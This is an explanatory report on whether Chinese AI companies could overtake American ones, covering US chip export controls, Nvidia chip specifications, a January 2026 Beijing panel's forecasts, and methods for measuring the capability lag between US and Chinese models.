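# Can China overtake the United States in AI within a few years? Chips, efficiency and work culture

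## The two AI industries, their chips and the American export rules

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from the United States and China. American companies have led since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but Chinese companies have followed closely enough that people in both countries now ask whether China could overtake the United States. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, some of China's best-known AI researchers discussed how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within three to five years. One answer was "quite high". Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance below 20 percent and called even 20 percent very optimistic, according to Liu in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

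Lin's reason was a shortage of compute, the computing power behind AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Building a model (training) and running it for users (inference) require the same chips, so a company that is short of them has to choose between serving its customers and building its next model. Lin said American companies were putting massive compute into next-generation research, "whereas we are relatively stretched thin". The US government caused part of this shortage deliberately. Since October 2022 it has used export controls, rules that forbid or license the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, to keep the best hardware out of China. Since November 2026 the controls have also covered some remote use of the chips.

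In this debate, the frontier is the level of the most capable models publicly released at a given time. The lag is the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other side reaching it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, is among those that try to measure it. The lag depends on more than chips, because developers also differ in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability they get from a fixed amount of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with a quarter of its rival's chips and methods four times as efficient has the same effective compute, at least until the rival copies the methods.

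A mixture of experts is a model design that saves compute by using only a small part of the parameters (the numbers set during training) on each piece of text. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also saves compute. Some people attribute China's speed to hard work, often summed up as 996 (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week).

### Who builds the models and who pays

Gul (2026) observes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American AI frontier is largely a contest among three companies. OpenAI makes the GPT models and has raised tens of billions of dollars from investors that include Microsoft and SoftBank. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes Claude, and its backers include Amazon and Google. Google funds its Gemini models from its advertising and cloud businesses and designs its own AI chips. All three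 companies sell access to their best models but keep the parameters secret.

Chinese AI companies vary more in their origins and funding than American ones. DeepSeek, which startled the industry in January 2025 with a strong model that it said had cost little to build, began as a side project at a hedge fund. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from China's main AI conference, says that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and that its valuation rests on its standing as a national champion and the expectation that the state will support it. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is a startup with venture money from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. The large internet companies fund AI from their other businesses: Alibaba from online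 shopping and cloud computing, Tencent from games and the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance from TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin.

Money separates these groups as much as talent does. Chinese startups have fewer investors to draw on than American ones, and Liu describes how this pushed Z.ai and its competitor MiniMax to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Z.ai raised $560 million and MiniMax raised $620 million. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered Nvidia graphics cards with a list price above $35 billion, more than sixty times the proceeds of Z.ai's listing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). If a Chinese company does take the lead, it will need funding on the scale of these internet companies or the state.

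Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, and considers this a strength because no single failure would remove China from the race. Graylin and colleagues saw the field shrinking, with more than 100 models on the conference floor in 2025 and far fewer a year later. But the question put in Beijing was about one leading company, and a smaller field may help such a company, because a fixed stock of scarce chips leaves each developer with little when dozens share it.

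Most of these developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and their reasons are mostly commercial. Chinese consumers and businesses "do not pay for software", as the investor Jenny Xiao told Liu, so developers lose less revenue by giving their models away. Alibaba gains cloud customers who want somewhere to run Qwen, and startups gain outside programmers who build on their models. Open release also offers some protection against American sanctions, because others could keep using products built on a company's open models if Washington sanctioned it. Lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that no official had pressed them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's decision to keep some of its own closed as a business matter. This could change, as Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits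 on foreign access to China's most capable models.

### What an AI chip does

A language model is largely a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. To process a token (a word or a piece of one), a chip multiplies the numbers that represent the token by the parameters, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. The chip's arithmetic speed is the number of operations these units complete per second.

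By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. A hypothetical but realistic model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, would therefore need 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 6 × 10²⁴. The H100, the standard training chip of 2023 from the American company Nvidia, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40 percent of that. At that sustained rate, training would take about 475 years on one chip, or about seventeen days on ten thousand chips if they lost no time waiting.

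A chip's arithmetic units can sit idle while they wait for data from memory. The model's parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory next to the chip, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data travels from there to the arithmetic units. This rate is often the first limit on inference, because a model writes one token at a time and the chip must read every active parameter again for each token. At one byte per parameter, Nvidia's H200 needs about 10 milliseconds to read 50 billion parameters and only about 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Companies reduce the problem by answering many users in one batch, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. Even so, a chip with fast memory and modest arithmetic speed can be very good at inference.

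Slow links between chips can also leave expensive arithmetic units idle. A model with a trillion parameters in total takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and an H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need eight chips. Training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. The thousands of chips in a training run therefore hold different parts of the model or work on different batches of text, and they must exchange results at every step.

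### The rules from October 2022 to the H200

The American rules are best understood as a series of attempts to choose which of these properties to restrict. Nvidia's specifications show what the company built after each attempt.

| Nvidia chip | Arithmetic (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Links between chips (gigabytes per second) | Position in China |
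|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 600 | Barred from October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | Sold until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | Barred from October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | Sold until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | Sold from 2024; halted April to July 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | Sales by licence since January 2026 |
| B300 | about 2,250 | 8.0 | 1,800 | Barred |

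The Commerce Department's first rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence for chips that reached both a performance score of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. The score is the arithmetic speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 scored 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600. Nvidia then slowed the links to 400, left the arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and later the H800. The slower links made large training runs somewhat less efficient for Chinese developers.

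In October 2023 the department closed that gap by requiring a licence for any chip that scored 4,800 or more, regardless of its links. It also restricted weaker chips with high performance for their area. These changes ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia's replacement, the H20, scored 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400. But the rules did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100, with only about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic performance. The rules therefore limited training far more than inference. This mattered more as developers came to rely on models that produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, because that reasoning is done during inference.

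The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and let them resume three months later. Becher describes this reversal in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. By then, Chinese officials were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

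The largest loosening came in December 2025, when President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Every earlier chip for China was a cut-down product, but the H200 is a full training chip with nearly seven times the H20's computing power. A rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The H200 fits under both limits, while the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, exceeds them. The chips travelled from their factory in Taiwan through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

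### What may be sold in December 2026, and what Beijing lets in

Under the export rules, Nvidia may not sell the B300 to Chinese buyers. It may sell the H200 to buyers for whom it has a licence, and it may sell the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that complies with the export limits. The RTX PRO 5500 accounts for the $35 billion of orders, but BNN Bloomberg reports that Nvidia told partners to expect perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the quantities they had requested. That would be a few hundred thousand of the more than six million cards that Chinese customers want.

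Far fewer H200s have been delivered than approved. Nvidia and its American rival AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to a congressional report summarised in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

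Beijing caused much of the gap. In the summer, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received the first import approvals in August, on terms that kept most of each company's American allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

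The figure of 600,000 chips is somewhat doubtful. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either most of the stockpile came through sales that Nvidia recorded elsewhere or has yet to record, or the sources were wrong about its size. The figure of 10,000 per company is a safer guide to what Chinese developers had installed by the autumn. They wanted more chips, and the price of an eight-chip H200 server on the unofficial market had tripled in a year to over 6 million yuan.

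Supply then stopped from the American side too. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The licences remained in force, so shipments could restart without a rule change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that the existing restrictions were the right ones.

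Congress disagrees. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export-control bills, covering chips and chipmaking equipment, and looked likely to pass within days. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Commerce Department already bars those sales, but under a rule that a president can loosen, as happened with the H200. A president would need Congress to loosen a statute.

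### What the controls are for, and the main objection

In October 2022, the Commerce Department justified its export rules by saying that China was using advanced chips for weapons, for faster military decisions and for surveillance that violated human rights. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had set out in a speech the broader goal of keeping as large a lead as possible in basic technologies such as advanced chips. Washington still fears that the best accelerators would speed up China's AI and help its military, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026).

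The controls could slow the Chinese military's use of AI while doing little to hold back China's commercial developers, so whether they are working depends on which aim they are judged by. Judged by Sullivan's goal, the trend looks poor. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the controls began, and that by July 2026 it had seemingly shrunk to weeks. "Weeks" is at the low end of the estimates, and Chow was writing days after strong releases from Moonshot and Alibaba, in a newspaper that Alibaba owns. The shrinking lead does not prove that the controls failed, because it might have shrunk faster without them.

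The main objection to the controls is that they strengthen the industry they are meant to hold back. When Nvidia cannot sell, Chinese developers buy chips from Huawei and other domestic makers. Those makers use the revenue and their customers' complaints to improve the next generation, and programmers write software for Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's. China ends up with a supply that Washington cannot cut off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued along these lines and called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the first step of the argument is hard to dispute. By his account, Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips fell from near monopoly to practically nothing.

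Supporters of the controls reply that demand for Chinese chips does not create the ability to make them, and that the controls also restrict chipmaking equipment. The consultant Paul Triolo told Liu that the problem for AI developers who turn to domestic chipmakers is that "they can't get the volume". Engineers at the 2026 conference put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leaders, and adapting models to run on them takes time that the engineers would rather spend on other work. Graylin and colleagues write that supporters see these difficulties as the policy working as intended, and a congressional projection that China will not match the H200 until 2028 suggests that the policy is buying time. Critics answer that China will keep whatever workarounds it develops, while Washington can revise its controls at any time.

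Beijing's handling of the H200 complicates the objection. Selling China good American chips can keep it dependent only if it accepts them, and in 2026 its government turned most of them away while Chinese companies were paying triple prices on the unofficial market. This suggests that offering American chips no longer stops China's drive for self-reliance. A critic can reply that three years of bans made Beijing so determined.

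## Deciding what would count as overtaking, and what experts have estimated

People who disagree about whether China will overtake the United States in AI often have different events in mind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported in July 2026 that America's commanding lead was gone, partly because a new Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see). Six months earlier, Lin had put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world within three to five years at 20 percent at most. Both could be right, because a model can win one kind of test for a few weeks while its maker stays behind overall.

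If a forecast specifies an event and a date, anyone can check later whether it came true. "Overtaking" can mean at least five events, some much more likely than others.

### Five events and a test for each

The easiest kind of overtaking to achieve is a brief lead, in which a Chinese model takes first place in a ranking for a day. This has already happened for a single task. In July 2026, Kimi K3 reached first place in the web-development ranking of Arena, a widely followed system in which people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The evidence on broad rankings conflicts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025. But State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, written before the autumn, found that no Chinese model had yet reached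 first place in Arena's overall ranking.

The State of AI Report is an annual review run by investors, who make predictions each year and grade them the next. Their record on this question shows why forecasters should fix the test in advance. In 2025 they predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard". In explaining the prediction, they required a lab to take first place in a ranking of broad ability and hold it through routine updates, and wrote that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". In *AI predictions for 2027*, they graded the prediction a hit because Kimi K3 ranked first in web development. They conceded that this was not "overall or sustained model supremacy", so the prediction was a miss by their earlier standard. They also publish their hit rate, which is 33 of 69 so far, and this gives them a reason to grade themselves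 generously.

A sustained lead is harder to achieve, because the leading model has to stay ahead of its rivals' next releases. A reasonable test is whether Chinese models hold first place on two named broad rankings at the end of each month for six consecutive months. Six months usually gives each of the big American companies time to respond with a new model.

A company can hold a sustained lead in public rankings without being the world's most advanced, because the rankings don't cover models its rivals have kept internal, which may be better. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A test of which company leads therefore needs some human judgement. One could choose twenty AI researchers in advance, several of them from neither country,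 and ask them on the closing date which company is the most advanced, counting whatever they know about unreleased models. A Chinese company would pass if most of them named it and it had also held a sustained lead in the rankings during the previous year. The vote would help account for unreleased American models, and the ranking requirement would keep a company from passing on reputation alone.

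The test also needs a rule for which companies count as Chinese. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy the company, as Liu reports. The simplest rule is to assign each company to the country where it has its headquarters on the closing date, though a successful Chinese team would then no longer count as Chinese if it moved its headquarters abroad before that date.

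China could also lead by originating the next major method. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, introduced the current kind of reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025 and scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for o1. DeepSeek caught up within months, but OpenAI had taken the risk of finding out whether the method worked. For China to lead in this sense, a Chinese team would have to demonstrate a method first and American companies would have to copy it. A workable test is whether at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they use the method in their main models. This test could miss a real case, because these companies keep many of their methods secret.

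The remaining event is a lead in use or cost, which a country can achieve with good models that aren't the best. Liu cites a study by OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models. In that study, Chinese open models' share of usage rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 percent in 2025. Programmers who use a marketplace probably care more about price than most customers do, and the figure excludes everyone who uses ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app. A test of use should therefore specify where usage is measured. A test of cost could be based on who sells the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score.

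| Event | Test, with a deadline of 10 January 2031 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brief lead | A Chinese model is first in a named broad ranking on any one day | Achieved in a ranking for one task; disputed for broad rankings |
| Sustained lead | Chinese models are first in two named broad rankings at six month-ends in a row | Not achieved |
| Leading company | Most of twenty researchers chosen in advance name a Chinese company that has held a sustained lead in the past year | Not achieved |
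| Next major method | Two of the three main American companies say they use a method that a Chinese team demonstrated first | No clear case on the scale of reasoning models |
| Use or cost | Chinese models handle over half the text on a named marketplace in a named month, or the cheapest model above a fixed score is Chinese | Ahead among open-weight models |

The deadline is five years after the Beijing panel, the end of the period the moderator asked about. Under these tests, a company counts as the leader only if it has a sustained lead, which includes a brief one. Anyone who gives a Chinese company a 20 percent chance of becoming the leader must therefore give a Chinese model at least a 20 percent chance of a brief lead, and probably a far higher one.

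Invented numbers can show how much the two differ. Suppose that companies compete for first place in a broad ranking ten times a year, and that a Chinese model has a 5 percent chance of winning each time. Over five years, the chance of at least one Chinese win is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, but the chance that a Chinese model is in first place on the closing date is only 5 percent. This calculation treats the fifty contests as independent. In practice, a company that wins once is more likely to win again, which lowers the 92 percent, but a large difference would remain. Someone who expects China to "take the lead" and someone who expects it not to "be in the lead" may therefore have the same forecast.

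### What the Beijing panel said

Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted the panel on 10 January 2026 at their AGI-Next summit. The discussion is available in English in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, a translation cut to about half the original length, and in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, which is more condensed. The panellists were Lin; Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently joined Tencent; Yang Qiang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology; and Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist. DeepSeek sent nobody. Yang Zhilin, chief executive of Moonshot, whose model caused the excitement in July, gave a talk but did not sit on the panel, so the discussion includes no estimate from Moonshot.

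The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that in three to five years "the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team", and what it would take for China to turn from a follower into a leader. He did not say what a company had to be most advanced in, and the panellists interpreted the phrase differently.

Yao answered first, without giving a number. In ChinaTalk's translation he called the probability "actually quite high" and himself "fairly optimistic", while Geopolitechs quotes him as "very optimistic". He argued that whenever someone discovers something, China can reproduce it very quickly and often improves on it in particular areas, as it did in manufacturing and electric vehicles.

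He said China already had the electricity and infrastructure, but if compute became the bottleneck, it would also need breakthroughs in lithography (the machines that print circuits onto silicon) and in the software that developers use with its chips. Chinese AI companies also needed paying business customers, at home or abroad, because American firms were more willing than Chinese ones to spend money on tools that raise productivity. Above all, he thought China needed more people willing to bet on untested ideas.

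Yao's argument is about following quickly, and it supports some of the five events much better than others. If American companies keep making the discoveries and Chinese ones keep reproducing them within months, China could well take brief leads and win on cost. It could lead for longer if American progress slowed. The argument gives no reason to expect China to originate the next major method, and Yao did not claim that it would. When Li asked earlier in the discussion which company was most likely to lead a new paradigm (a new basic approach to building AI) by 2027, Yao named OpenAI.

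Lin called the question dangerous because speakers at such an occasion were not supposed to be discouraging. He gave a discouraging answer anyway, starting with America's much larger supply of compute. But he saw one opportunity for China. Companies short of chips have to design their algorithms and computing systems together, which rich companies have little reason to do, and the next step could be to design a model and its chip together.

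Alibaba had missed such a chance before. In 2021 its chip team, which needed three years to bring out a new chip, asked Lin whether models would still use the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) by then. Lin replied that he did not even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Models did keep using the transformer, and he told the panel that he regretted not pushing the chip team harder. If a new chip still takes three years, a project started on the day of the panel would deliver in January 2029, just as the period in Li's question begins, so this opportunity could affect the answer only if companies seized it almost at once.

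Lin said the probability of Chinese innovation was not very large, but real. When Li pressed him for a number, Lin said, "I think it's 20%," and added that this was already very optimistic.

The press mostly reported a lower figure. Liu quotes Lin as saying "below 20 percent", and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also gives less than 20 percent, while both translations of the discussion give exactly 20 percent. The difference may come from translation, since Lin was speaking Chinese. It matters little, because Lin regards 20 percent as the optimistic end in every version, so the figure is better treated as his ceiling than as his best guess.

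Other changes in the press matter more. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Lin put the chance of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs" at less than 20 percent. Li had asked about leading by any route, and a company could also lead by copying quickly and executing well. Readers of the Business Today version might add the chance of those other routes and conclude that the total was higher than 20 percent, but in the transcripts Lin's number already includes them. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* presented the figure as the speakers' shared estimate, although Yao had called the probability quite high and Lin was the only panellist who gave a number.

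Yang Qiang compared AI with the internet, which also began in the United States. China caught up quickly and produced world-leading applications such as WeChat. He expected the same variety of applications in consumer AI, but thought businesses would follow more slowly because of their corporate culture and reluctance to pay. He recommended that Chinese companies learn from Palantir, an American firm that adapts general software to each customer's operations. Yang's forecast is about how AI will be used, and his comparison is weak evidence of who will build the most advanced models, because WeChat's success did not require China to invent the internet or make the best network equipment.

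Tang made the day's gloomiest remark in his own talk, before the panel. He warned that people excited by recent Chinese open releases might think China had surpassed America, when "our gap might still be widening". His reason was that most American models were closed. On the panel he acknowledged that Chinese companies were behind in research, but thought conditions were improving. He said younger researchers were bolder, and the government could help by giving people like Lin more time for research and less delivery work. He gave no probability, but he expected a new paradigm in 2026 and said Zhipu was working to lead it.

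### Estimates from outside the panel

In November 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang made the best-known forecast of a Chinese victory, telling a summit in London that "China is going to win the AI race" (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025, *Will China win the AI race?*). He cited China's energy supply, its researchers, and the danger that a ban on advanced American chips would spur Beijing to develop its own. He soon softened the remark, saying in a statement that China was "nanoseconds" behind America and that America should win by racing ahead and attracting the world's developers. The two statements are hard to reconcile as forecasts, but both support the case for selling more Nvidia chips abroad. Because Huang set no date and did not say what winning meant, his forecast can't be proved wrong.

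Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, made a more specific forecast in an outlook published on 28 October 2026. According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *彭博行业研究：到2030年中国将在8个关键行业领先，包括AI大语言模型* (2026), its analysts expect China to lead eight of seventeen key industries by the end of 2030, including large language models. They also write that American models may keep a slim lead at the very frontier, and that neither country is likely to dominate. They see China's advantage in software optimisation, which suits it to low-cost AI, and they expect China to narrow the gap in semiconductors without becoming fully self-sufficient. The forecast is therefore mostly about use and cost, and although it seems to contradict Lin, a reader could accept both it and Lin's view about the leading company.

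Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also looks beyond the best model. In July 2026, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, The Nightly quoted him as saying that if Chinese models kept improving as they had, "the race will really be about deploying frontier capability not building it". It also reported that Moonshot had just stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could keep serving existing ones. *US-Chinese AI model*, published by Observatorio Global UDLAP, reports Fedasiuk's view that export controls slow the expansion of China's AI but have not stopped its development. If he is right, a Chinese company could match the best American model and still lose most of the world's customers because it lacked the chips to serve them.

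Two other observers think Beijing cares more about use. Kyle Chan told a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted AI to improve factories, hospitals and government services, and were not aiming at artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work. He added that China's best models were still several months or more behind. Campbell (2026) argues in *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* that this emphasis on scale and practical use may prove decisive while America pursues breakthroughs. A government that wants wide use above all may spend its scarce chips on inference and accept second place at the frontier. China would then be more likely to lead in use, but less likely to have the leading company.

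People often treat estimates of the present gap as forecasts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said in June 2026 that America was only six to nine months ahead. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told DW that the Chinese "are now at the frontier, trying to pull well ahead". Neither remark is a forecast of who will lead in 2030. A follower that depends on the leader's discoveries can stay six months behind for a decade.

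| Who and when | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, November 2025 | China "is going to win" | Undefined, with no date |
| Yao, January 2026 | "Quite high" | Leading company, mainly by following quickly |
| Lin, January 2026 | 20 percent at most | Leading company |
| Yang, January 2026 | Hopeful, no number | Use, with consumers first |
| Tang, January 2026 | The gap may be widening | Present gap |
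| David Sacks, June 2026 | America is six to nine months ahead | Present gap |
| Fedasiuk, July 2026 | The contest moves to deployment if the trend continues | Use |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | China leads in language models by the end of 2030, though perhaps not at the very frontier | Use and cost |

Lin's estimate is the only one that puts a number on a stated event and period. He gave it reluctantly on stage eleven months ago, and it has more influence on this debate than one person's guess should.

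### What the speakers stood to gain

Lin and Tang both had reasons to sound pessimistic. Beijing had not yet let in the H200 chips that President Trump had cleared for sale a month earlier. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) mentions an analyst who suspected the speakers of lobbying Beijing to allow purchases of powerful Nvidia chips. A researcher who blames China's poor prospects on a shortage of compute makes the case for such purchases, whether or not he intends to. Li closed the panel by openly appealing for more capital and compute, and Tang similarly asked for government help.

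They also had reasons to sound optimistic. Lin himself said the occasion called for good cheer. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong that same week, which gave Tang, its founder, a reason not to say publicly that his industry may be falling further behind. His warning is more credible because it went against that interest, though wanting state support also gave him a reason to make it.

Public modesty may have lowered the estimates a little, though there is no good way to measure by how much. Lin told the panel that he cared about solving real problems and did not mind if his models were not the best in the world. This could have been modesty or his actual view. The lobbying theory is a better explanation for the speakers' focus on chips than for Lin's number, which he gave only after Li prompted him.

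Yao had an incentive to sound optimistic, because he had just taken a senior job at Tencent and would need to recruit researchers. But he spent most of his answer on China's weaknesses, which suggests he wasn't only promoting his employer.

Among the outsiders, Huang has by far the most direct interest, since he sells the chips in question. Sacks has argued against heavy regulation, and his estimate is useful to opponents of safety rules for American companies, who can argue that a short lead leaves little time for caution. Bloomberg Intelligence sells research to investors and gains little from either answer, though a forecast that China will lead in eight industries attracts more attention than a forecast of a rough tie.

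### Which disagreements are real

Yao and Lin answered the same question on the same day, so their disagreement looks the most genuine. Part of it may still come from how each man treated the conditions for a Chinese lead. The overall probability is an average of the chances of a lead with and without those conditions, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose Yao would give a Chinese company a 60 percent chance of leading if China solved its problems with chips, customers and risk-taking, and a 5 percent chance if it did not. If China has a 30 percent chance of solving them in time, the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 21.5 percent, which is close to Lin's figure.

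Yao may not have meant it that way. He called the probability high before he listed any conditions, so a listener would naturally take that as his overall view. If it was, the two men do disagree, probably about how soon China can obtain enough chips. Better information about chip supply could settle much of that dispute, but it would do little to settle an argument about Chinese culture.

Tang's warning that the gap might be widening seems to conflict with Stanford HAI's finding, published a few months later, that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", but the scores behind that finding are consistent with both views. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 in Arena's ranking and Alibaba's scored 1,449, the highest Chinese score that Stanford HAI lists. On Arena's scale, a 54-point lead means that people should prefer the stronger model's answer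 about 58 percent of the time (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−54/400)) ≈ 0.58). An ordinary user might hardly notice that difference, but it might matter a good deal to a company that wants the best available model for difficult work.

Stanford HAI also reports that the best closed model was 3.3 percent ahead of the best open-weight one, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024, and describes this gap as having "reopened". Anthropic's lead over Alibaba in the same ranking was similar, at 3.7 percent, but Stanford HAI described it in the opposite way, apparently because the American lead had been shrinking while the lead of closed models had been growing. The growing lead of closed models supports Tang, because he was comparing open models with closed ones and Chinese developers release most of their models openly. The percentages don't measure how many months of work separate the two sides, and the scores exclude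 unreleased models.

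## Measuring how far behind Chinese models are

To estimate how many months China is behind, analysts choose a set of tests, combine each model's results into one score, and find when an American model had the same score as the Chinese one. In the spring of 2026, this method gave lags of two to eight months. The choice of tests explains much of that range, and the way of counting months explains most of the rest.

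### Turning scores into months

CAISI (2026) borrows its method, item response theory, from the design of exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task in a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) as an exam question. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its capability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. CAISI does not know either value in advance, so it finds the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Here, that record covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

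Under this formula, the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a more capable model has better odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales capability so that 400 points mean ten times the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds of V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 should solve a task 93 percent of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time, and 61 percent of the time if V4 Pro solves it one time in ten.

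The factor of 14 applies to single tasks. The difference looks smaller on a whole test, because most tests include some tasks that both models solve easily and others that neither can solve. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent and V4 Pro 46 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about 4.4 times as high.

To express the gap in months, CAISI looks for an American model with a similar score. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In a July assessment, CAISI (2026) matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, with GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025.

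Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, applies the same theory to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how steeply scores rise with capability. On the resulting Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To measure the lag, Epoch takes the best Chinese model on each day and counts back to the last day when the best American model was at most one point ahead of it. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen.

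The fourteen-month lag runs from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, while the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months. An average that includes GPT-4 therefore probably overstates the normal lag.

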